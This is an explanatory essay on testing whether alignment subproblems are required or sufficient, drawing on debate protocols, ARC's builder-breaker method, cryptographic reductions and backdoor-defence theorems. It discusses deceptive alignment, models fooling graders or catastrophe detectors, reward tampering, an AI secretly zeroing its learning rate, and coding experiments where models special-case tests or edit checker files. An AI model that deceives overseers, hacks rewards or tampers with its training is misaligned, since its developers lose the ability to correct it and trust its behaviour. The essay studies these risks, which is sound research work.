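The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error. Until then, any graph of the debate agenda would have had a faulty arrow at one of its most important points, with no visible sign of the error.

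In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen designed a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to pursue. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can check at random one of the papers she counted as support, and he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, he might have to check all 50, so he objects and wins. The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the older one held on average. Honesty is also each debater's best policy, whatever the other does.

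Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If a protocol treats human judgement as a black box, querying it without using any knowledge of how it works, no design can handle these problems substantially more efficiently than theirs. Researchers who want to extend debate to more delicate problems therefore have to give up the black-box assumption. This is a rare case in alignment of a necessity claim proved for every route, including protocols that nobody has invented yet. The theorem applies only to debate protocols within their mathematical model.

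The training claim has much less support. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that theorists have mostly analysed the game as if the debaters already knew how the judge decides. Training may never find a winning honest strategy, even if one exists. When they model debaters who must learn what persuades the judge, they find cases where opposed debaters can never learn the right answers but cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. Even the adversarial contest, the defining feature of debate, may therefore have a bypass in some cases.

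The incentive claim also depends on good judges. Buhl and colleagues plan to use AI models that simulate human judges, so they need people to judge debates accurately and the models to judge as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference that bears on the second requirement. If the simulated judges also fail to correct their judgements through debate, good human judgement won't be enough to support the claim.

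Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues show that some errors can do disproportionate damage. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct learning problems in which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, the number of mistakes grows roughly in step with k. The result concerns the worst-case placement of wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show that random errors are this harmful, but it does mean that the claim that a few errors won't matter needs its own evidence.

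### A graph of the whole field

In 2026 Gunnar Zarncke tried to draw one dependency graph for the entire alignment field. Zarncke named eleven open problems, including value learning, corrigibility and inner alignment, and restated them as propositions that are either true or false. Some problems had to be split to do this. Corrigibility, for example, became two propositions, one that people's ability to correct an AI survives under pressure and another that the channel they use for auditing is free from capture. Some arrows in the graph stood for logical entailment and others for parts making up a whole.

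The graph showed extrapolated volition as an alternative route that bypassed five of the other problems, like the invitation in the travel example. If it really did bypass them, none of the five was required on every route. Zarncke suggested that extrapolated volition might be worth reconsidering.

Extrapolated volition had no inputs in the graph, however, because Zarncke had modelled it as a black box. Fault-tree engineers use a diamond to mark an "undeveloped event", one whose causes nobody has analysed. In a graph of a research agenda, such a node can look like a short cut when its prerequisites simply haven't been analysed. Zarncke had noticed the ambiguity and mentioned that the problem might instead be unsolvable. On 22 August, after feedback from readers, Zarncke revised the graph and no longer treated extrapolated volition as a separate route. The graph then showed no way around the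 five problems, although nobody had proved anything new about them.

With an AI model's help, Zarncke also wrote parts of the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One lemma states that if the judge is correct and both debaters play optimally, the outcome of a simple debate matches the truth. Another gives an example in which a single error by the judge leads the debate to a false conclusion. Zarncke used them to argue that debate needs a separate guarantee that nobody has compromised the judge.

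A commenter who read the code called these results trivial. In the simple game, a judge who can evaluate every basic statement can work out the answer without any debate. The example of judge error shows only that a wrong judge can give a wrong verdict. The commenter said another theorem consisted of elementary inequalities between whole numbers with debate-related names attached. The commenter thought true reductions of alignment's open problems would be valuable, but doubted that this method was producing them.

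Zarncke accepted most of this, agreeing that the lemma about correct judges restated the rules of the game, that the name of the theorem about inequalities was misleading, and that the code had taken the hard results about debate from earlier work without reproving them. Zarncke maintained that one counterexample refutes the unqualified statement that debate certifies truth. That is correct, but Buhl and colleagues already list good human input among their key assumptions, so the counterexample doesn't weaken their argument.

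The commenter was also suspicious of how often the code used the keyword "axiom", which tells Lean to accept a statement without proof. Zarncke replied that most of these axioms were the propositions linking the open problems, and that they were hypotheses for people to check. So Lean had verified the small lemmas but not the links between problems, which the argument depended on. A proof checker would probably have caught a mistake like the one in the debate preprint, where a theorem didn't hold under its own definition. But it can't check whether a definition of "debate" matches what happens when two AI systems argue, or whether an axiom about corrigibility is true.

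A formal graph is therefore only as reliable as the claims on its arrows. Labelling the unproved claims as axioms, as Zarncke did, at least makes them easy to find. An analyst can do the same without code by marking each arrow as proved, tested or assumed. On the debate graph, the arrow from stable arguments to correct verdicts would now count as proved, given an accurate judge. The arrow from human judgement to truth would count as tested, with some experimental support, and the arrow from finished training to a global equilibrium would still count as assumed.

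## Third step: test whether each subproblem is enough and whether it is required

Each arrow marked as assumed still needs two separate tests. Researchers test whether a subproblem is enough by looking for a way to solve it and still miss the goal. They test whether it is required by looking for a way to reach the goal without it, or for a proof that no such way exists.

### The builder and the breaker

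ARC tests sufficiency with the builder-breaker procedure. One researcher, the builder, proposes a method and argues that it would keep an AI system safe. Another, the breaker, describes a world where the method fails, consistent with the known facts about AI. The builder then changes the method, or states an assumption that rules out such worlds, and the breaker tries again. Under ARC's worst-case standard, the breaker's world must be plausible but need not be likely.

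ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes developers who build a second model, a catastrophe detector, to estimate how likely each output of the main model is to cause a catastrophe. They want the main model's average score to be tiny across the inputs it will receive. The breaker objects that a main model smarter than the detector could fool it. Even with a perfect detector, the developers would have to measure the average. If one input in a billion leads to catastrophe, a million random inputs will contain no example 99.9 per cent of the time. The builder now has two subproblems where there seemed to be one: building a detector that the model cannot fool, and estimating the frequency of events too rare to sample.

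The builder can also attack the breaker's story. Suppose the breaker imagines an AI that predicts the world by simulating every atom and has no concept of a person or a diamond. The builder can reply that the story is inconsistent, because no computer could simulate every atom of a world that contains itself, so it isn't a valid counterexample to the method. But the breaker can repair the story by imagining an AI whose model is coarser than atoms and still unlike a human's, and the method then has to work for that AI too.

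The forum post *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the procedure as cooperation, with each role guarding against a different kind of error. The builder should make as few assumptions as possible and state each one, because every assumption is a way for the plan to fail. A builder who thinks a counterexample is improbable has to explain why. The post also suggests counting how many assumptions could fail without ruining the case for safety. If three arguments each rely on a different pair out of three assumptions, one argument will still stand when any single assumption fails, so no single assumption is required for the case as a whole.

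A commenter on the post objects that the procedure can drive researchers away from easy solutions. Suppose developers train a model on human data, then reward it for approaching a diamond. The breaker points out that the same rewards are also consistent with a model that cares only about the reward process. The commenter fears that researchers will then dismiss simple reward training and turn to increasingly strange schemes, instead of finding out which training conditions produce which motive. The post's author replies that the builder is free to make that argument, and that researchers who get stuck should go back to ideas they had set aside.

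The commenter is right that a method that fails in one plausible world might still work in ours. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's researchers wrote that they could describe a failure for every training strategy they had thought of, but that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". ARC also acknowledges in a summary of its methods that the procedure may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

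A method's survival shows only that nobody has broken it yet. The strength of this evidence depends on who tried to break it and how hard they tried. The best people to try may be those with no stake in the method. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* directs readers to a series of objections by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher.

Researchers also need to run the procedure on the whole agenda. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* observes that alignment has a list of established subproblems but no specific plan for combining them. A team could therefore find a solution to its own subproblem that withstands every attack but that the next team can't use.

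### Reversals

Three tests can help determine whether a subproblem is required: a reversal, a bypass, and removal in an experiment. A *reversal* turns any solution to the goal into a solution to the subproblem, which is the opposite direction from the reduction behind the agenda. Only a reversal can show that every route to the goal requires the subproblem, because it applies to all solutions, including those nobody has invented.

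Cryptography has some of the clearest reversals, many of them involving one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate because factoring the product appears to be hard. In *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography*, Goldreich calls this gap between easy computation and hard inversion necessary and sufficient for much of modern cryptography. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved much of the "necessary" half in 1989 by showing that a solution to any of several basic tasks, including private-key encryption, would yield a one-way function.

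Rompel's *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* (1990) includes a short proof that secure signatures require one-way functions. A digital signature scheme gives its user a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check the signatures. A program generates both keys from a random string. The function that takes this string, runs the program and outputs only the public key is easy to compute. Anyone who could invert it could find a random string that produces a stranger's public key, run the program on that string to get a matching secret key, and forge the stranger's signature. So if the scheme is secure, the function must be one-way.

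The argument uses no details of the scheme, so it covers every secure signature scheme that anyone will ever design.

The other half, that any one-way function is enough to build signatures, took Rompel much more work. Naor and Yung had already shown how to build signatures from a function that shortens its input and makes it hard to find a second input with the same output. But some one-way functions ignore half of their input, so finding a second input is trivial. Rompel solved this problem in stages, making some of the matching inputs hard to find, then most, then all. *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions* later pointed out that nobody had published a complete proof of this construction.

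A subproblem can also be required without being enough. In secret-key agreement, two people who share no secret use a public channel to agree on a key that no eavesdropper can work out. This also requires one-way functions. In *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations*, Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990) asked whether it is enough to have one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that never give two inputs the same output.

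They studied an imaginary world, because most cryptographers believe that one-way permutations and key agreement both exist in the real one. In the imaginary world, everyone, including the eavesdropper, can consult a black box that computes a randomly chosen permutation, which is certain to be one-way. They proved that if P = NP, meaning roughly that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, an eavesdropper could break every key-agreement protocol in this world. So anyone who proves that a protocol is secure with any one-way permutation in the black box also proves that P ≠ NP, a major unsolved problem in mathematics.

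Impagliazzo and Rudich also warned against overinterpreting their result. They knew of one general cryptographic construction, a scheme for proving one's identity, that needs the circuit computing the function, not just a box that returns its values. A key-agreement protocol could conceivably use the circuit similarly. Their theorem therefore rules out most standard techniques, specifically those that need only the box.

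Alignment researchers can rarely prove anything this cleanly, but they can attempt informal reversals. Suppose the goal is an AI that tries to do what its operators want. If they want to know what it believes, it will try to tell them. Reaching this goal therefore appears to provide most of a solution to ELK, though the AI might still fail to put its knowledge into human terms. The reversal does not work for the goal of avoiding takeover, because developers might avoid a takeover by keeping a dishonest AI under tight control, which would give them no way to learn what it believes.

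### Bypasses

A subproblem is not required if even one route to solving the main problem works without it. Theorists have proved that such routes exist for a problem about *backdoors*, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on particular inputs, called triggers. Suppose a tax office buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The model is accurate on ordinary returns, but the seller has secretly made it approve certain people's returns whatever they contain.

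The tax office would be safe if it could learn for itself what an honest model would answer, or if it could detect which models contain backdoors and refuse to use them. Either ability would be enough, but theorists have found ways to protect the office that require neither.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) define backdoor defence as a game played with a class F of functions, each mapping every n-bit string to 0 or 1.

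1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over the inputs and a function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but the chance that it disagrees on a random input must be at most ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

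The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ, even against an attacker who knows the strategy. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender would do no better than guessing.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε)).

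Here d is the *VC dimension* of F, the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible combination of answers. Θ omits a constant factor. If d is 1,000 and the attacker can change one answer in a million, the defender fails on the order of once in a thousand games.

Real defenders have limited time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They compare defence with learning. A class of functions is *efficiently learnable* if an efficient algorithm, given random inputs and their correct answers, can almost always find a close approximation to any function in the class.

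"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as the attacker alters the model's answers on a small enough fraction ε of inputs. The defender labels some random inputs with the suspect model's answers, trains a new model on them, and repeats this with fresh samples. The new models then vote on the suspect input. Small samples seldom include an altered answer, so the majority usually matches the original model's answer. If the suspect model disagrees with the majority, the defender rejects the input.

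The converse fails, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, because their answers have no pattern. Defence is still trivial, because any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, which leaves the attacker no near-copy of f. They also modify the class so that near-copies exist, and the defender can still win by checking whether the function treats the suspect input as a special case. They conjecture that similar classes exist without the shared source.

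Their more natural example is the decision tree, which checks one bit of the input at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the checks the tree makes on the suspect input and reject the input if there are too many.

To see why this works, take trees with at most 1,000 leaves and let ε be 1/2⁶⁰. Suppose f reads *a* bits of the trigger and f* reads *b*. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits, which is at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs. This share can be at most ε, so *a* + *b* must be at least 60. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth k with probability 1/2ᵏ, so with 1,000 leaves it has less than one chance in a million of reaching depth 30 or more. The attacker chooses f before the trigger is drawn at random, so *a* is almost certainly below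 30, and *b* is then above 30. A defender who rejects inputs at depth 30 or more will therefore almost always win.

Defending a decision tree takes no longer than running it once, which is faster than any possible learning algorithm for these trees, but this doesn't show that they can't be learned efficiently. An efficient algorithm can learn them if it may choose which inputs to ask about. Whether one can learn them from uniformly random examples was an open question. Christiano and colleagues had no natural class that was efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and they called finding one a central challenge. The evidence that learning is not required therefore comes from an artificial class, while decision trees show that defence can be faster than learning.

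Detecting backdoors is the other subproblem that can be bypassed. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who cannot break standard cryptography. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) calls it premature to conclude from this that no defence could be fully secure. A defence might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash germs off their hands without being able to see whether any are there.

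Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers (strictly, remainders modulo n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it to add the two results. For 7 + 5 with *u* = 3, the program computes 10, then 2, then 12. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, since 0.85³ is about 0.61. If the user repeats this with many random values of *u* and takes the most common result, the chance of error becomes tiny, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

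Using related methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a buyer can neutralise backdoors when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a family that includes shallow decision trees). They require the cleaned model to be essentially the same whether or not the original contained a backdoor. The buyer doesn't need to inspect the model's code or trust its seller, but does need to know something about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues show that every method needs an assumption of this kind.

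The two papers also limit the attacker differently. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the task but not the trigger, while Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose which input to corrupt but not the task, so a bypass proved for one version of the goal may not work for the other.

### From backdoors to deceptive AI

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI behaves well while it detects signs of training and stops cooperating when they disappear. The honest function f represents a cooperative model, f* represents a deceptive one, and the trigger represents an input that reveals that training is over. The attacker represents the training process, which nobody designed to be malicious.

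ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains where the analogy fails. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so a defence that relies on random triggers may not work against it. Another weakness of the learn-and-vote defence is that it trains new models by much the same process that produced the deceptive one. Checking the depth of a decision tree seems more promising, because the defender examines how the model reached its answer. But Christiano and colleagues had few examples of such defences, and none for neural networks.

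They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. An attacker can scramble such a circuit so thoroughly that the defender learns nothing useful by reading it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact construction, but trained networks are already hard to read. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the whole training process. Extra information would help in the theorem too, since a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger.

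The theorems count against the claim that protection from hidden behaviour always requires detecting it in the finished model. They do not provide a working alternative for large neural networks. In particular, nobody has shown that the right behaviour for a general-purpose assistant is close to a linear function or a polynomial.

### Removal in an experiment

Researchers can also remove a subproblem's solution from a system, or replace it with something simpler, and see whether the system still reaches the goal. If it does, the solution wasn't required for that system under those conditions. If it fails, its design may depend on the solution, but another design might not. Neither result settles what future systems will need. Experiments on how rewards shape a model's goals, which bear on outer and inner alignment, have the same limitation.

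ARC ran a comparison of this kind on ways to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. It compared methods inspired by *heuristic explanations*, which are mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does, with two simpler approaches. One sampled random inputs and counted how often the rare output appeared. The other, red-teaming, searched for inputs that produce it. ARC reports that the explanation-based methods did better than random sampling but no better than methods based on red-teaming. For those models and outputs, good estimates evidently didn't require explanations.

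However, red-teaming fails in some theoretical cases. A model might compute something like a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can find an input that produces a given output. No search would then find the dangerous input, but an explanation that treated the scrambled output as random could still give a sensible estimate of its probability. Whether explanations are required therefore depends on whether the goal covers such models. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

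A removal experiment is most informative when the tested systems resemble the ones the goal covers. If the goal is an AI that can help with research under supervision, an experiment on today's best models may nearly settle the question. The same experiment is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that might be trying to pass the test.

### Two common errors

The first error is to conclude that no alternative exists because nobody knows of one. The history of digital signatures shows why this is a mistake. According to Rompel, the first scheme secure in his strong sense relied on the difficulty of factoring, or more generally on special pairs of functions. Later schemes needed only a trapdoor permutation, a one-way permutation that becomes easy to invert with a secret piece of information. Naor and Yung then removed the need for the trapdoor, and Rompel showed that any one-way function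 is enough. At each earlier stage, a researcher who looked only at the known schemes could have wrongly concluded that the current ingredient was essential. The converse result, that no secure scheme can exist without a one-way function, showed that the search could stop.

An analyst who cannot find a reversal can still say which alternatives an argument rules out. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view, describes ARC's plan to monitor a network throughout training and record structure as it forms. The author writes that "we believe" this monitoring is necessary for probes that a hostile model can't defeat, because cryptographers think it possible to scramble a finished program beyond analysis. That is a strong argument against relying on the finished weights alone in the worst case. To show that monitoring is required, ARC would also have to rule out other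 sources of help, such as a training method that prevents scrambling. Goldwasser and colleagues' results suggest that, for some tasks, it may also be possible to make a model safe without analysing its weights at all. Finding the same problem in different agendas doesn't show that solving it is required, since the agendas may share a blind spot.

The second error is to mistake a restatement of the goal for progress towards it. For example, the subproblem "build a detector that flags every unsafe action" could be nearly as hard as the original problem of AI safety. Such a subproblem easily passes the sufficiency test. It may even pass the necessity test, because anyone who reached the goal could solve it.

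ARC's *mechanistic anomaly detection*, a proposed tool for noticing when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, runs this risk. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes it as a potential solution to both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, but says that its author "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set it aside while working on why models perform well.

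A subproblem can be as hard as the goal and still be worth isolating. Secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do, so the two problems are equivalent in that sense. But one-way functions have a short definition, plausible examples, and many uses elsewhere in cryptography, so reducing signatures to them gave researchers something simpler to study. An alignment subproblem should offer a comparable advantage. An analyst can ask whether anyone has solved a small version of it, whether researchers could recognise a solution, and whether a failed attempt would teach them anything they could not have learned by working on the goal directly.

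## Are outer and inner alignment required?

Outer and inner alignment are the two steps of a plan for building an aligned system. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) quotes an interview in which Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, described the plan. The first step, outer alignment, is to find an objective that captures what people want, ideally exactly. The second, inner alignment, is to build a system that has taken on this objective and does no optimising beyond pursuing it. Christiano added that people generally can't look at a system and tell which part is outer alignment and which is inner, and that he mostly uses the terms when talking about this kind of plan.

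Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper that defined both terms, later restated them using what he calls a training story. The story has a training goal, which describes the model the developers hope to get, and a training rationale, which explains why training will produce that model and not another. Outer alignment then concerns the choice of reward, and inner alignment concerns the rationale for expecting a model that optimises for it. (A reward here is any score that training uses to adjust a network, including the "loss" in other kinds of training, where lower is better.)

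Hubinger thought this wording exposed the biggest mistake in the original terms, which presume that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned reward and then get a model that optimises for it.

Both steps are required on that route, because a system that faithfully pursues a bad objective is dangerous, and a good objective doesn't help if the system pursues something else. It doesn't follow that every route needs both, and Turner argues that each step may be harder than alignment itself.

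### An objective that is safe to maximise

Turner uses the example of an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Under the two-step plan, a grader scores every possible course of action by how many diamonds it seems likely to produce, and the AI picks the one with the highest score. An AI that pursues exactly this objective optimizes for scores, not diamonds. If fooling the grader would get a higher score than making any number of diamonds, the AI will fool the grader.

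He is 95 per cent confident that such graders can always be tricked. The number of possible plans is exponentially large, the AI searching through them may be superintelligent, and success in the real world has no precise definition. He compares the scheme to building a machine that cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that it can't make toasters without making diamonds.

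The plan may even be impossible if taken literally. Some physical device has to produce the reward, and an AI that can affect the device can raise the reward by tampering with it. Developers could penalise tampering, but the penalty would apply only until the AI had taken over the device. If the AI lost 1,000 points on each of ten steps and then gained one extra point on each of a million, it would still gain 990,000 points overall. This argument applies only to an AI that cares mainly about the device's output, which is the kind of AI Turner wants developers to stop aiming for. An AI that cared about diamonds themselves would have no motive to trick the grader, so the grader would not have to withstand attack by a superintelligence.

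Turner also points out that researchers have not found an objective that is safe to maximise, whether the goal is to satisfy human values, make diamonds, or copy one strawberry and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry is a much simpler goal than satisfying human values, so he infers that the difficulty comes from demanding a grader that nobody can trick. The inference is reasonable, but these failures are little evidence of whether other routes are easier. He grants that the failures are equally likely whether shaping an AI's thinking through rewards is easy or hard.

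Turner's essay includes a dialogue with an imagined defender of outer alignment, who says that some objectives are harder to game than others, even if none is perfect. Turner answers that, within the two-step plan, a strong enough optimiser will find the remaining flaws. The defender also suggests a grader that gets smarter along with the AI. Turner replies that the grader would have to correctly grade every plan the AI was ever clever enough to think of.

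One reader of the essay offered a more modest defence, arguing that a grader should keep matching what the developers meant in the new but ordinary situations that come up in training. It may not need to handle bizarre inputs that only an adversary would look for, such as a sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes whoever sees it. But if it sometimes mistakes cubic zirconia for diamond, the AI's values may drift towards something the developers did not intend. Turner was not convinced that a more robust reward was the natural remedy. Even if the reader is right, being correct about the situations that come up in training is a much smaller demand than being impossible to trick.

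### What a reward does to a network

Turner's second objection is that a reward does not have to describe the goal. During training, the reward determines how an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, which tends to strengthen whatever computations led to the reward. The network doesn't receive the reward as an instruction. Engineers could delete the reward program between two updates and restore it in time for the next without affecting the network.

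He calls the reward a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, though the trainer only cares about lifted paws as a step towards standing.

The language model GPT-3 is another example. Training rewarded it only for predicting text accurately, yet people can easily prompt it to pick out hard examples for its own future training, which would make its predictions worse. So it doesn't act as though its goal were low prediction error.

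On this view, Turner would concentrate on rewards in early and middle training, when people can still judge what the system does. A superintelligent AI that did not want to be changed could secretly set its learning rate, which controls how much each training update changes it, to zero. Accurate grades for its most sophisticated plans would then have no effect. But the two-step plan requires the grader to grade those plans correctly.

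The obvious objection is that nobody can yet predict what values a given reward will instil. One reader accepted the whole account of how training works and concluded that alignment is harder, because developers have even less control over the result than they thought. The imagined defender adds that researchers at least know how to write and analyse rewards, and that attempts to understand training in detail also have a poor record.

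Turner agrees that a precise theory is unlikely to arrive in time. Such a theory would predict, for instance, which kind of network trained on which data will acquire the concept of a diamond and act on it. But he points out that the two-step plan doesn't avoid the problem, because getting a network to pursue its reward exactly also requires knowing what rewards instil. He has found no detailed account of what such a network would look like inside. He accepts that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour than bad. Where success is easy to check, as in chess, he would reward winning.

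That answer is correct but limited. Ignorance about training counts against both routes, so it gives no reason to prefer the two-step plan. But the answer doesn't give developers a working alternative, and Turner says he isn't offering one. He has weakened the case that every route requires outer and inner alignment, but only a working route that doesn't require them would refute that claim.

### How human values arose

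Third, Turner objects that exact pursuit of the reward is unnecessary and unnatural. The human brain's reward circuitry responds to things like sugar and helps shape what people value, but people do not generally try to maximise its activity. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not doing so.

A medical case from the 1980s shows what direct pursuit can look like. Doctors implanted an electrode in a woman's brain to relieve chronic pain, and she found she could use it to give herself intense pleasure. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

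By the two-step plan's definitions, ordinary human values are failures of inner alignment. Turner concludes that developers who insist on inner alignment rule out the only process known to have produced values that people can live with. The imagined defender replies that engineers didn't build planes with flapping wings. Turner accepts that AI may differ from people and estimates that the human example provides about one bit of evidence, enough to turn even odds into two to one.

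That seems a fair amount of weight to give the human example. People show that a mind can come to care about others without pursuing its reward exactly. They don't show that developers can train a neural network to do the same, or that the result would be safe with irrevocable power over everyone, which hardly anybody would give to another person. The example is more useful for modest goals, such as building an AI that helps with research under supervision.

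Turner also doubts that an AI must have only one goal. An AI that strongly valued both protecting people and making paperclips would consider both, so developers might not have to get all of its values right. He admits that this assumes values work in a particular way. A weak value might also disappear, as when someone who avoids spiders decides they are interesting and goes to therapy to lose the aversion. People would not want an AI to get rid of its concern for them in the same way.

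Demanding perfect behaviour in every situation might even do harm. Suppose an AI already cares about people, and its developers search for situations in which it would leave the laboratory without permission. They find one where it believes somebody outside will die unless it leaves at once. Penalising it for leaving may weaken the concern for people that made it safe. Turner raises this as a theoretical worry and still sees a place for such training.

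### A definition that removes much of the dispute

Hubinger privately gave Turner a looser definition, under which the aim is a model that has the goal the reward describes. If the reward is for collecting gold coins, developers want the model to care about gold coins rather than the reward.

To test this definition, Turner imagined a trainer who watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin. The AI could fool the trainer by covering the glass with a screen showing a false scene. This flaw could ruin the plan under the strict definition but need not under the looser one, because an AI that cares about gold coins has no reason to put up the screen. In the resulting dialogue, which Hubinger accepted as a fair representation of his view, he agrees that the flaw is harmless in principle. But he expects developers to need further rewards in practice,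 to rule out an interest in silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception.

Turner objected much less to this version and thought it compatible with some of his own ideas. The remaining disagreement is about how good a reward has to be, and in which situations. Researchers can partly settle this by experiment.

The looser definition also makes a weaker claim about how to divide up the problem. If the aim is to build an AI that tries to do what its operators want, then "choose the right goal for the AI and make sure that it acquires that goal" nearly restates the problem. Every way of building such an AI requires these two steps, but only because they no longer describe a particular plan.

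### Correct answers that taught a bad habit

If a correct reward were enough, a model trained only on good answers should not learn to cheat. In 2025 Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner tested this by training GPT-4o-mini on coding problems. Each prompt contained several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong case specially. The researchers counted any such special treatment as a hack.

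They first generated ten answers to each problem, using an instruction that encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. The model hacked 28 per cent of the time. They kept honest answers and used an AI judge and their own inspection to remove any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples, all with an honest final program. They then trained the model on these answers as if it had produced them without the instruction.

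On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. When the training prompts kept the original instruction, the same answers made it hack less. Without the instruction, the honest examples were almost as harmful as a set made up entirely of hacks. However, the all-hack set still included the instruction, and one commenter thought this made the comparison misleading.

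The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. In half of these passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32 per cent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 per cent it noticed that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers. The model noticed that a test expected 20 when the right answer was 0, considered adding a special condition to satisfy the test, and then wrote a correct program. Training on this example rewards both the correct program and the thinking about how to get round the problem.

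When a reader asked for random samples, Azarbal provided ten, of which two looked suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. Several readers predicted that the effect would mostly disappear if the training data contained only the programs, but the team had not run that test. Another reader suspected that the judge had missed some hacks. Azarbal replied that the data set was small enough to check many examples by hand, and that she had found and removed two or three.

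Another possible explanation was that the data carried a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up, since models sometimes pass on traits to copies of themselves through text that seems unrelated to those traits. To test this, the team trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. Still, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it in every model, so such a signal can't be the whole explanation.

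Turner saw the result as support for his view that rewards reinforce the computations behind an answer. One commenter noted that this combines the claim that training reinforces the reasoning a model writes down with the claim that it reinforces the hidden computation that produced the answer. The experiment mainly tests the first claim. A defender of outer alignment could add that the labels were perfect only for the final programs, and that a better objective would have graded the reasoning too. The result shows that rewarding the right outcomes is not enough, but it doesn't rule out that a reward covering everything the developers care about would be enough.

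### Flawed rewards that did little harm

The opposite case is a reward that a model can earn by cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by editing the file that checks its answer. Of eight models trained directly on this flawed reward, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

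Khalifa and colleagues next trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, roughly 1.2 per cent of which cheated, before applying the same flawed reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had previously been honest, now cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles, while Llama3.1-8B still hardly cheated. When they removed the cheating examples from the imitation data and repeated the experiment with the Qwen model, it almost never cheated and solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles.

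The reward was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The outcome also depended on what each model had already learned, as we would expect from Turner's account.

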